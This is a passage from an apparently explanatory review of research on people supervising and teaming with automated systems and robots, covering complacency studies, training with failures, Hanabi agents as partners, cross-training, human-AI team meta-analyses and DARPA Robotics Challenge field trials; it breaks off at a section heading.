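In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied.

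Some of these people supervised a machine that was consistently unreliable, so an unreliable machine doesn't necessarily keep its supervisor alert. Changes in its reliability while she is watching may matter more.

People who only had to monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This is more encouraging than Bainbridge's account of vigilance, at least for half-hour sessions. It also suggests that giving the rescue worker a second robot, or a radio to answer, could do more harm than the extra minutes of inattention would on their own. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such studies, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The review finds it in experts as well as beginners, and concludes that simple practice doesn't cure it.

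Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position, but the evidence about them is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Some studies found that the automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of ordinary driving.

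### What more automation does to recovery

Other experiments varied how much of the job the machine did. A meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss combined 18 of them. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 means every step up in automation went with a better result, and −1 means every step up went with a worse one.

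More automation generally helped routine performance while it worked, with an average correlation of +0.51. After the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34, based on nine experiments). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29). People tended to report a lower workload, but that result was weaker and varied a good deal between experiments. In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, people controlled a simulated robotic arm, and more automation went with better routine performance, lower workload and less awareness, with a perfect rank correlation for each.

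The trade-off was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the mine, that would be the difference between software that marks possible survivors on a map and software that decides which gallery to search next. Six experiments covered this shift, and their correlation for manual recovery was −0.90. That figure is less reliable because only two of the six appear to have measured manual recovery. One was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), and the other came from the same Berlin research group.

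These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, because the researchers counted only whether a difference was statistically significant. Taking two seconds longer to recover could count as much as crashing. The correlations therefore don't show whether more automation makes a team less safe, which also depends on how often the automation breaks down. None of the 18 experiments prepared people for the breakdown by having them practice with failures.

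### Being told about failures and meeting them

It is easy to warn people that a machine can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether a warning works as well as practice in which the machine does fail. They recruited 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one for not following instructions. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. The students could check the aid by clicking on gauges, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They had two other tasks at the same time, recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

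The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On another day, the researchers introduced the aid, told everyone that it could fail and warned them to check it. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half the students. For the other half, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

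| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge checks per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The first pair of percentages fits 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so the groups were tiny, but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance. In the earlier formula, the practice cut the share of failures missed by a factor of more than four. To get the same result with the students who had only heard a warning, engineers would have needed an aid that missed alarms less than a quarter as often.

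By the second missed alarm, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The warned group seems to have learned from one real failure what it had not learned from the warning. So practice with failures may mainly improve a supervisor's response to the first failure on the job, which may be the only one she encounters if the machine is very reliable.

The benefit was also narrow. At the last fault, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair that the aid recommended, and those who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met wrong diagnoses in practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't check the gauges any more often when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. The rescue worker would therefore need to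 practise with a robot that gets stuck without reporting it and, separately, with one that recommends the wrong passage.

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Still, students who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Checking may have helped them, or people who check carefully may also be better at diagnosis.

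*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from overlooking problems that an aid misses or from following its bad advice. The Berlin results support this for instructions, since every participant had been warned. Practice with missed alarms made the first oversight much less common but did not prevent it entirely, as about one student in five still made it.

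### Novices and experts with a tunnel robot

The students in Berlin differed because the researchers gave them different practice. Researchers more often compare people who already have different amounts of experience. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at CSIRO and Monash University. The researchers used a questionnaire to class 11 as novices, 11 as intermediates, who knew something of robotics but not this simulator, and 5 as experienced. The experienced group was small because few people know the simulator, which CSIRO built for its own robots.

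Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, based on maps from a robotics competition. The screen showed the robot's growing map, its planned route and its camera images. People could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The session then stopped, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward from the waypoint to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would explore.

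Every run contained a planned failure. The robot got stuck in a narrow passage in the first tunnel and at a dead end in the second. In the third, it drove back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. In the fourth, it got stuck near an obstacle after a steep slope. The researchers measured each person's timing against the moment when the robot had been at the failure point for ten seconds.

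Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced supervisors. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. Experienced supervisors gave the robot more time to recover on its own, and one of them thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have been better in the second tunnel. They also tended to direct the robot away from the trouble, whereas novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow passage in the first tunnel.

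The robot explored more when experienced or intermediate supervisors intervened than when novices did or when it ran alone. The difference between the novices' results and the robot's own was not statistically significant, and some novices made the results worse. In the third tunnel, the robot did best without help. Its real mistake came near the end of the run, and only a few people recognised and corrected it.

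The evidence for these group differences is weaker than the reported statistics make it appear. Each of the 27 people supervised one run in each of four tunnels, giving 108 runs across 12 combinations of tunnel and experience. The main tests used 108 − 12 = 96 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence left for estimating chance variation. Jiang and colleagues therefore treated every run as if a different person had supervised it, but someone who is impatient in one tunnel is probably impatient in the next. A test of experience should compare people, which leaves 24 degrees of freedom (27 people minus 3 experience groups).

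The correction could change the conclusions. The timing result would remain significant at the usual 5% level if each person's four runs were unrelated, but not if they had a correlation of about 0.2 or more, which seems quite possible. The overall result for the area explored falls just short of that level with 24 degrees of freedom, even if the runs were unrelated.

The published figures for area are also inconsistent. The residual variation is about 150 times too large for the test results reported with it, probably because of a typing error. Some comparisons between groups are significant at the 0.1% level although the overall test is significant only at the 3.6% level, which is harder to explain. The overall test's 96 degrees of freedom are also consistent with the unaided robot having run only once per tunnel, which would be weak evidence of whether people did better or worse than the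 robot.

The rules of the experiment probably penalised novices too. Anyone who placed a waypoint early could not place another when the planned failure arrived, whereas in a real mine they could intervene again. The number of runs in the analysis also implies that everyone intervened in every tunnel. The experiment therefore measured when people step in, but could not measure how often they miss a failure or when they would rightly have left the robot alone. The third tunnel came closest to testing for needless intervention, and most people intervened there without needing to.

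The results also don't show that training made the difference. The researchers didn't decide who became an expert, and people who choose to spend years with a robot simulator may have been better at this to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to train some novices on the simulator and not others, as the Berlin researchers did with the aid they studied.

### Should the robot ask for help?

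Of the 27 participants, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to ask rather than leave them to decide when to step in. Judging from the test statistic, 16 or 17 gave this answer. The preference looked stronger among novices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Requests for help would suit people who find it hard to judge when a robot is in trouble, but the ThriftyDAgger experiments showed that a robot can fail without asking. A request for help is also a kind of alarm, and the Berlin experiment suggests what could happen when a supervisor has learned to wait for an alarm that doesn't come.

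Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate a supervisor's expertise from her behaviour and adjust how much they prompt her. Asking her how confident she feels would be a poor way to judge expertise, because novices and experienced supervisors gave similar answers. On average, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experienced supervisors at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. Eight people's ratings were missing, and the reported test statistic is more than twice what these averages and their spread imply, but the gap between intermediates and the other groups is probably large enough to hold up despite both problems. Intermediates may have been less confident because they had learned enough to notice what could go wrong.

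### How trust rises and falls

Supervisors' trust in a machine is different from their confidence in their own interventions, and it can change from minute to minute. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) tried to predict those changes by asking 51 people to supervise a simulated swarm of robots looking for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The supervisors could spread the swarm out to search faster or draw it together to confirm survivors better. They also did subtraction problems during the search and reported whenever their trust went up or down. The simulation paused if a supervisor reported nothing for 45 seconds.

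The researchers' model predicts trust at the next moment from trust now:

next trust = A × trust + B × performance + G

Performance here means how fast the swarm has been finding survivors lately, compared with a benchmark based on its longer record. The researchers fitted the numbers A, B and G to people's reports. They fitted one set for when the swarm was doing better than the benchmark and another for when it was doing worse, so the model can describe people who lose trust faster than they gain it. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust changes.

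The researchers sorted people into three groups by their values of A, which sets how slowly trust changes. They called 59% ambivalent, because their trust changed at similar speeds whether the swarm did well or badly. They called 33% pessimistic and 8% optimistic. These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 in total, so two participants seem to be missing from the sorting. For the pessimistic group, A was 0.988 when the swarm did badly and 0.997 when it did well, so trust moved halfway to the level it was heading for in about 57 steps of the model in bad patches and about 230 in good ones.

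The labels describe the groups only loosely. The fitted B for the pessimistic group is negative, so finding survivors unusually fast lowers the group's predicted trust. Perhaps these people judged the swarm by something other than its recent finds. The optimistic group has only four members, and the researchers chose three groups because using more produced groups with only one member.

Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. In the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the largest prediction errors were smaller with a model of the group than with models of individuals. The researchers think this happened because people responded differently in the two sessions, so a model that closely fitted the first was too specific for the second. If a person's pattern of trust can change after a 30-second break, a robot that adjusts its behaviour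 to a profile of its supervisor will have to keep updating the profile.

The researchers judged these models by how well they predicted people's reported trust, but did not test whether that trust was calibrated or whether people who reported more trust missed more failures. The frequent questions may also have made people think more about the swarm's performance.

### Two hours in a laboratory and months on the job

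In the Berlin test, the aid failed three times in 100 minutes, and the CSIRO robot had a planned failure in every run. Real machines that people supervise for months may fail far less often. Suppose the mine robot makes one dangerous error every 100 eight-hour working days, or one every 800 hours. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers each spent two hours at the simulator, so at that rate only about one volunteer in 400 would have met a failure. Researchers who wanted to see 20 supervisors each handle a failure would need about 16,000 hours of supervision.

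Experimenters therefore make failures more frequent, but this changes the behaviour they want to measure. After one missed alarm, the warned students in Berlin were nearly as alert as those who had practised with failures. An average over many failures mostly describes people who have recently seen the machine fail. The first failure is the most realistic, but each volunteer can experience it only once. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied first failures in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let people get used to automation that worked correctly, then compared responses when it first gave wrong advice with responses when it first gave none.

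Volunteers in a laboratory know they are in an experiment and may suspect that something is about to happen, and they see even the first failure after only an hour or so. They are probably more alert than a supervisor in her sixth uneventful month, such as the inattentive test driver in the fatal crash at Tempe, Arizona. But volunteers have little to lose if a simulated spacecraft runs out of oxygen, and most have used the system for only a few hours. A supervisor who knows her machine well may notice a strange noise or a slow turn that means nothing to a student. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

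Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex technology differs from simple technology in kind, and would rather build principles from evidence gathered in complex settings. Their argument is a good reason not to apply the percentages to complex systems. For example, we can't conclude that a trained supervisor at a mine will catch 82% of silent failures because 9 of 11 students in Berlin caught one.

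Comparisons between kinds of training may carry over better, because they don't depend on getting the failure rate right. If experiencing a failure during training helps students who expect trouble more than a warning does, it seems likely to help a supervisor who has stopped expecting trouble at least as much, provided she still remembers the training. The Berlin students took their test on the same day they trained, but a supervisor whose robot fails once in 100 working days might have to remember the lesson for months. Her employer would need to know how quickly it fades before deciding how often to repeat it.

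## Experiments on people and machines as teammates

A supervisor mostly watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. In other teams, the person and the machine both act, and the best action for each depends on what the other does next. Suppose the rescue worker and a robot carry a beam around a pillar. Either side would work, but if she goes left and the robot goes right, they drop the beam. Both partners can be good at the job and still fail as a pair because neither can predict the other. This problem arises whether people think of the machine as a teammate or a tool.

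### Hanabi

Researchers often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game, to study how partners predict each other. In the two-player version, the players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees her partner's cards but not her own. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint that points out every card of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hints and earns more mainly by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game. The score is the sum of the highest cards on the piles, so the maximum is 25.

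The players can communicate only through hints, so a good hint has to convey more than its literal meaning. Suppose a player points to one of her partner's cards and says it is red. He still doesn't know its number, but because hints are scarce, he may reason that she wouldn't have used one unless he could safely play the card now. If he plays it and she meant something else, he has probably wasted the card and used up one of the three mistakes the pair is allowed.

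Engineers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, and the copies can develop a code that nobody else understands. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists published scores for one such agent, SAD, which averaged 24.0 with a copy of itself but only 3.0 with agents it had not trained with.

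Another learned agent, Other-Play, was trained with a method designed to prevent private codes. It averaged 24.1 with a copy of itself and 22.5 with unfamiliar agents, but 15.8 with people in a small earlier experiment. The method assumes that the partner has also prepared to play with strangers, whereas people usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. It also doesn't remove every private code. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint as a signal to discard the fifth card. Given that hint, the man in the example would play his red card instead of discarding his fifth.

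### A rule-based partner and a learned partner

In the 2021 study, Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a strong agent that follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine adults played a practice game and then three games with each agent. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell participants which agent was which.

The scores with the two agents were not significantly different, although a study of this size could miss a small difference. But when participants compared the agents directly, they significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was more reliable. Opinion was split on the remaining question, about mental workload. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and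 he just throws it away".

The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced gave Other-Play much lower marks than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, so a partner they can't predict makes much of their knowledge useless. They also point out that experience correlated significantly with higher scores only in games with SmartBot. This is weak support for their explanation, because the correlations of 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play are too close to show a real difference.

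Scores rose significantly between the first set of three games and the second, so people were still learning the game while the researchers were measuring them. After fifty games, a person might learn to predict how Other-Play plays. The study shows how people react to a new partner, which matters more for a rescue team that borrows a robot than for one that works with the same robot for years.

### What makes people like a partner

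In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of an agent that engineers could measure without people and use to predict how people would rate it. Such a measure would be useful in training, because reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play.

The researchers first had agents play each other. Then 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing what the agents were, and rated each agent's teamwork out of 35. One of the eight agents chose legal moves at random. The correlations below leave out this agent, which was an outlier on many measures.

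| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely the agent's and partner's actions are linked (fitted with a curve) | 0.33 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with agents from the same training method | 0.23 |
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.05, not significant |
| How often it discards a card it should know is playable | −0.20 |

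A correlation of 0.20 means that scores with people account for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). Even the strongest measure in the table accounts for only about 11%. Winning more points together therefore did little to make people like an agent.

The ranking of the measures is less certain. The reported significance levels correspond to about 480 ratings, two per person, but the measures taken from games between machines have only one value per agent. With seven agents, one unusual agent can change a correlation a lot. For example, adding the random agent changed the correlation for variety from +0.30 to −0.09. The researchers doubt that the result for variety would apply to other work, since people on a production line may want a machine that repeats itself exactly.

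There is better evidence that people dislike obvious mistakes. Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had already received enough information to rule that card out as unplayable. The researchers also calculate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often is associated with a rating 9 points lower. However, in games between machines, none of the seven agents made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time, so an agent that made it one percentage point more often would be worse in this respect than any of them.

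A good move can also look like a mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid such moves, or explaining them to people in advance. Avoiding them could lower the team's score. For a rescue robot, explaining the move would be better if the odd-looking route is the only safe one.

### Learned partners that people can follow

Learned agents called Off-Belief received some of the highest ratings in the 2025 study, so people don't always prefer rule-based partners. Engineers train these agents in stages. The first version relies only on the information in the game and reads no hidden intention into its partner's moves. Each later version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. This prevents the agents from inventing a private code, so a hint tends to mean what a newcomer would expect.

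The researchers did not build Off-Belief from recordings of people. They wanted to test two agents that imitate human players, but nobody had released the models. They tested Any-Play, which resembles a training method that had worked well with people in the cooking game Overcooked. People rated Any-Play poorly in Hanabi, even though it was one of the two best agents at playing with unrelated machines, so a method that works well with people in one task may not work well with them in another.

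The 2025 study also didn't clearly reproduce the earlier preference for SmartBot, because people gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings. This may be because the two studies had different kinds of participants. Most people in the 2021 study considered themselves experienced, and its novices had rated the two agents similarly. The 2025 participants came mostly from a university's general volunteer pool, which probably included fewer keen players.

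### Students rate a human and two machines

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck added a human partner to the comparison. They had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with Rainbow, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. After each pair of games, the students rated how cooperative their partner had been, from 1 to 6.

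The human averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. On the item closest to predictability, the human and Piers both scored 3.7 and Rainbow scored 2.3. So people found Piers, a simple set of rules, as predictable as another person, at least over two games.

The students learned whether their partner was human or artificial after playing but before giving their ratings. Knowing this may have raised the human's rating or lowered the machines' ratings, and the gap of 0.4 between the human and Piers is small enough for that to matter. It is unlikely to explain the gap of 1.3 between the two machines, because the researchers identified both as artificial.

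But that gap doesn't show that learned partners are generally worse, because Rainbow had trained only with Piers, and agents trained with one partner usually do badly with others. Piers follows rules derived from human play. Attig and colleagues were testing a new questionnaire, so they needed partners of clearly different quality, and they predicted the order of the ratings in advance. The result shows that the questionnaire can be used to distinguish a good partner from a bad one.

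The Hanabi agents differ in more than whether engineers programmed or trained them:

| Agent | Source of its behaviour | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Rules that use common human conventions | Clearly preferred in 2021, similar to Other-Play in 2025 |
| Piers | Rules derived from human play | Slightly below a human |
| Random agent | A rule to pick any legal move | Lowest in 2025 |
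| Rainbow | Learned by playing with Piers | Far below Piers |
| Other-Play | Learned, with training meant to prevent private codes | Poor in 2021 and fairly low in 2025 |
| Off-Belief | Learned in stages, starting from literal play | Among the highest in 2025 |

The rule-based agents range from nearly human to the worst of all, and the learned ones range almost as widely. The agents people liked generally behaved in ways a human player could interpret. Programmers get such behavior with little extra effort when they copy human conventions, while engineers who train an agent have to choose a method that produces it. None of these studies compared a programmed agent with a learned one matched for skill and familiarity with human conventions, as a fair test would require.

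Skill is also hard to separate from the partnership. In scores that Siu and colleagues collected in 2021, Piers averages 17.3 with a copy of itself, compared with 23.0 for SmartBot and 24.1 for Other-Play. Yet students rated Piers almost as highly as they rated a person. People may therefore prefer a modest player with familiar habits to an expert with strange ones.

### Swapping roles

Engineers can make a machine more predictable before anyone works with it, or the person and the machine can learn to predict each other by practising together. Human teams often learn this through cross-training, in which members take turns doing each other's jobs. For example, a nurse who has stood in for an anaesthetist has a better idea of when the anaesthetist will need help.

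In *Human-robot cross-training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) applied cross-training to a person and a robot, who repeatedly switch roles while learning a shared plan. Suppose a person places screws and a robot tightens them. The robot could tighten each screw as soon as it is in place or wait until all of them are. When they swap, the person tightens the screws in the order she prefers, which shows the robot what to do. The robot places the screws, which shows her how it expects her to place them. After a few rounds, each should have a better model of the other's part of the job.

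Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with standard reinforcement learning techniques in an experiment with human participants. Teams performed significantly better with cross-training, and participants trusted the robot more and thought it performed better. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) report the same pattern in a later account of the work, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*. They also discuss using the robot's model of the plan to detect human errors, because the person may be acting inconsistently if the model fails to converge.

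The comparison favours cross-training as a whole, but several things could have produced the benefit. A demonstration contains more information than a reward. If the robot has eight possible actions, a negative reward rules out one of them, while a demonstration identifies the one the person wants. Robots that learn from corrections have the same advantage without swapping roles. The person may also have learned from the robot's turn at her job, which would be a benefit specific to cross-training.

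Researchers could separate these effects by breaking up the pairs after practice. If a cross-trained person also does better with a robot that has learned the same plan from someone else's demonstrations, she has learned something useful from swapping roles. If a cross-trained robot does better with a new person who has the same preferences, the robot has improved. An employer would want to know whether the person or the robot has improved, because copying a robot's software costs almost nothing, but every new worker has to be trained.

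### Understanding without better results

Co-learning is a broader idea: the person and the machine both keep adapting as they work. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) divides it into two alternating stages. The partners first adjust their behaviour to the task and to each other, and then communicate to retain what worked. For example, the rescue worker might notice that she and the robot clear rubble faster when she starts at the top, and then tell the robot to work that way from now on. Without the second stage, they might lose the habit by the next rescue.

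Researchers in the Netherlands have used simulated search and rescue to test ways of helping people and robots learn about each other. *Questionnaire used in human-AI co-learning experiment* (Schoonderwoerd, 2021) describes an experiment in which a control group did the task twice with a robot, while the other participants went through two planned sequences of interaction, designed to encourage this learning, after their first run. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues) reports a "Wizard-of-Oz" evaluation in a similar task, in which a person behind the scenes plays the part of the machine. This method lets researchers test a way of working together before anyone has built a robot capable of it, but it can't show that a real robot would learn its part.

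Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues later built a simplified search-and-rescue task for a person and an intelligent robot (*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, 2025). Maathuis and Cools report in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) that planned co-learning in this study could improve people's understanding of the task and their partner, but that this did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

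Understanding a robot better may not improve a team's performance, because knowledge helps only if it changes what somebody does. If a worker learns that the robot can't lift stones over 20 kilograms, but she was already moving the heavy ones herself, the team will be no faster. Or she may learn why the robot hesitates at doorways without being able to make it hesitate less. Explaining also takes time away from searching, so a short experiment may include all the time spent learning but only a little of the benefit.

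A quiz about the robot therefore can't replace measuring the team's performance. The practice with failures described earlier had a clearer effect, perhaps because it changed one specific habit, how often people checked their gauges. Understanding the robot may still be valuable if it prevents a rare accident, but an experiment with a few ordinary runs probably wouldn't detect that.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

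A team can work together smoothly and still do worse than one of its members working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the large review mentioned earlier, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

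The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tests with different scoring. On average, combinations of people and machines did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would beat the person by 6.4 points and trail the better of the two by 2.3.

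About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as when judging whether a hotel review was fake. On these tasks, people and machines together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. On creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, which made up 10% of the results, they did 0.19 standard deviations better. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

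It also mattered who was better to begin with. Combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

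In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the person had to know when to accept the advice. If the person and the AI err independently, at least one of them is right about 95% of the time with the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19) and 88% of the time with the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). People who knew the birds fairly well got most of the way to 95%. With the reviews, people would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when the machine is wrong.

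Dividing the work might avoid this problem, because each partner would do only what it does best, but just three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, an estimate far too uncertain to rule out a loss. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence, which many researchers had tried, made no significant difference.

A newer review suggests that better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did relatively better where the partners divided the work, but the experiments differed in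 other ways too, so dividing the work may not be the cause. AI agents carried out most of the review, and people checked only 30 papers at each step.

Little in either review is directly about robots. The search terms for the 2024 review included "AI" and "machine learning" but not "robot". In its typical experiment, a person receives advice and then decides, which is closer to the worker choosing a gallery from a map than to her carrying a beam with a robot. A robot often acts first, and she has to react in time. The review also left out jobs that neither partner can do alone, where the pair is obviously better than either. An example is finding a casualty when the tunnel is too dangerous for a person and the robot can't recognise a casualty by itself.

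Average performance can also be the wrong standard for a dangerous machine. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. Suppose a robot clears 100 loads of rubble a day alone and 90 with a human partner, but the partner prevents one roof collapse a year. The combination is worse by the review's measure, but a rescue service would still choose it.

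Comparing the team with each member working alone is still worthwhile for robots. In the ring-threading tests described earlier, arms with a supervisor succeeded every time, while the same policies alone failed in at least 27% of attempts, so the person improved the robot's results. To show that the robot also improved the person's results, researchers would need to have the person thread the ring by remote control from start to finish, then compare her success rate and time with the team's.

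## Field trials and robot competitions

Card games and simulators leave out much of what goes wrong with real robots, such as falls, overheated motors and lost radio links. Field trials include these problems, but every run is expensive, so researchers usually get few runs and can seldom change one thing at a time. Many military events that organisers call tests or experiments are demonstrations, which show that a machine did something at least once but offer no comparison.

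### Falls and operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the finals of a contest for disaster robots in Pomona, California. Each team had an hour to get its robot through eight tasks, including driving a car and using a power tool. Three teams completed all eight, and the winner, KAIST, took 44 minutes, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). The operators worked remotely and had a fast data link only some of the time.

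Several robots fell badly. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes a humanoid that fell while getting out of its vehicle and leaked hydraulic fluid, and another that fell in the first hours and apparently never recovered.

In *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018) used their own observations, along with reports that many teams volunteered about themselves, to find out what had gone wrong. They concluded that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve robot performance. They recommended giving operators more practice and using software to detect or prevent their mistakes.

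*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how, in the team's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion through an interface that had no protection against dangerous commands. The robot also got caught on debris. The crew had never practised freeing it, so they lost a lot of time, and the motors overheated, which made the robot even harder to free. More practice, another sensor or cooler motors might each have saved the run, so calling the failure an operator error is somewhat arbitrary.

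Atkeson's own team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, followed much the same advice. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe a controller that detected signs of a catastrophic failure, stopped and let a remote supervisor step in. This resembles runtime assurance, except that a person takes over after the stop. The team had no failures that required someone to go and help the robot. But in *Team WPI‐CMU*, Feng, Liu and colleagues also list extensive operator practice and additional sensors as parts of the strategy, so the result doesn't show how much the practice contributed.

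Boston Engineering (2022) summarises an evaluation that found success in the contest depended on high levels of technique and training, rehearsal in simulation, and combining data from several sensors. But a team with time to train its operators probably also had time to improve its robot, so results from across the contest don't separate the effects of the two. A fairer test would give the same robot to practised and unpractised operators.

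Operator errors can be the easiest problem to fix without being the most common. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes 33 timed runs with a humanoid robot that researchers were preparing for work with improvised bombs. The robot succeeded 19 times, fell 10 times and got into a walking position it couldn't recover from 4 times. The paper attributes most of the failures to wrong force readings, preset foot movements that caught on cinder blocks, and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position. More operator practice would probably not have prevented many of these failures. The operators did slow the robot down, since it spent half its time waiting for them even in the best cases.

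At the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a later contest for remotely operated robots, an operator flipped a robot by reversing into boulders he didn't know were there. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports this and also notes that the only humanoids that didn't fall had wheels instead of legs. A rear camera might have prevented the flip, and wheels largely solved the problem of falling, without any change in the operators' training.

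Humanoids have improved a great deal since 2015. IHMC, which came second in Pomona that year, says its newest robot can get through doors and sort objects automatically in tens of seconds, with little attention from an operator. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) contrasts this with the careful direct control the team needed at the contest. This is the developers' own account, and both the robot and its software have changed since then.

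### Searching with and without an operator's directions

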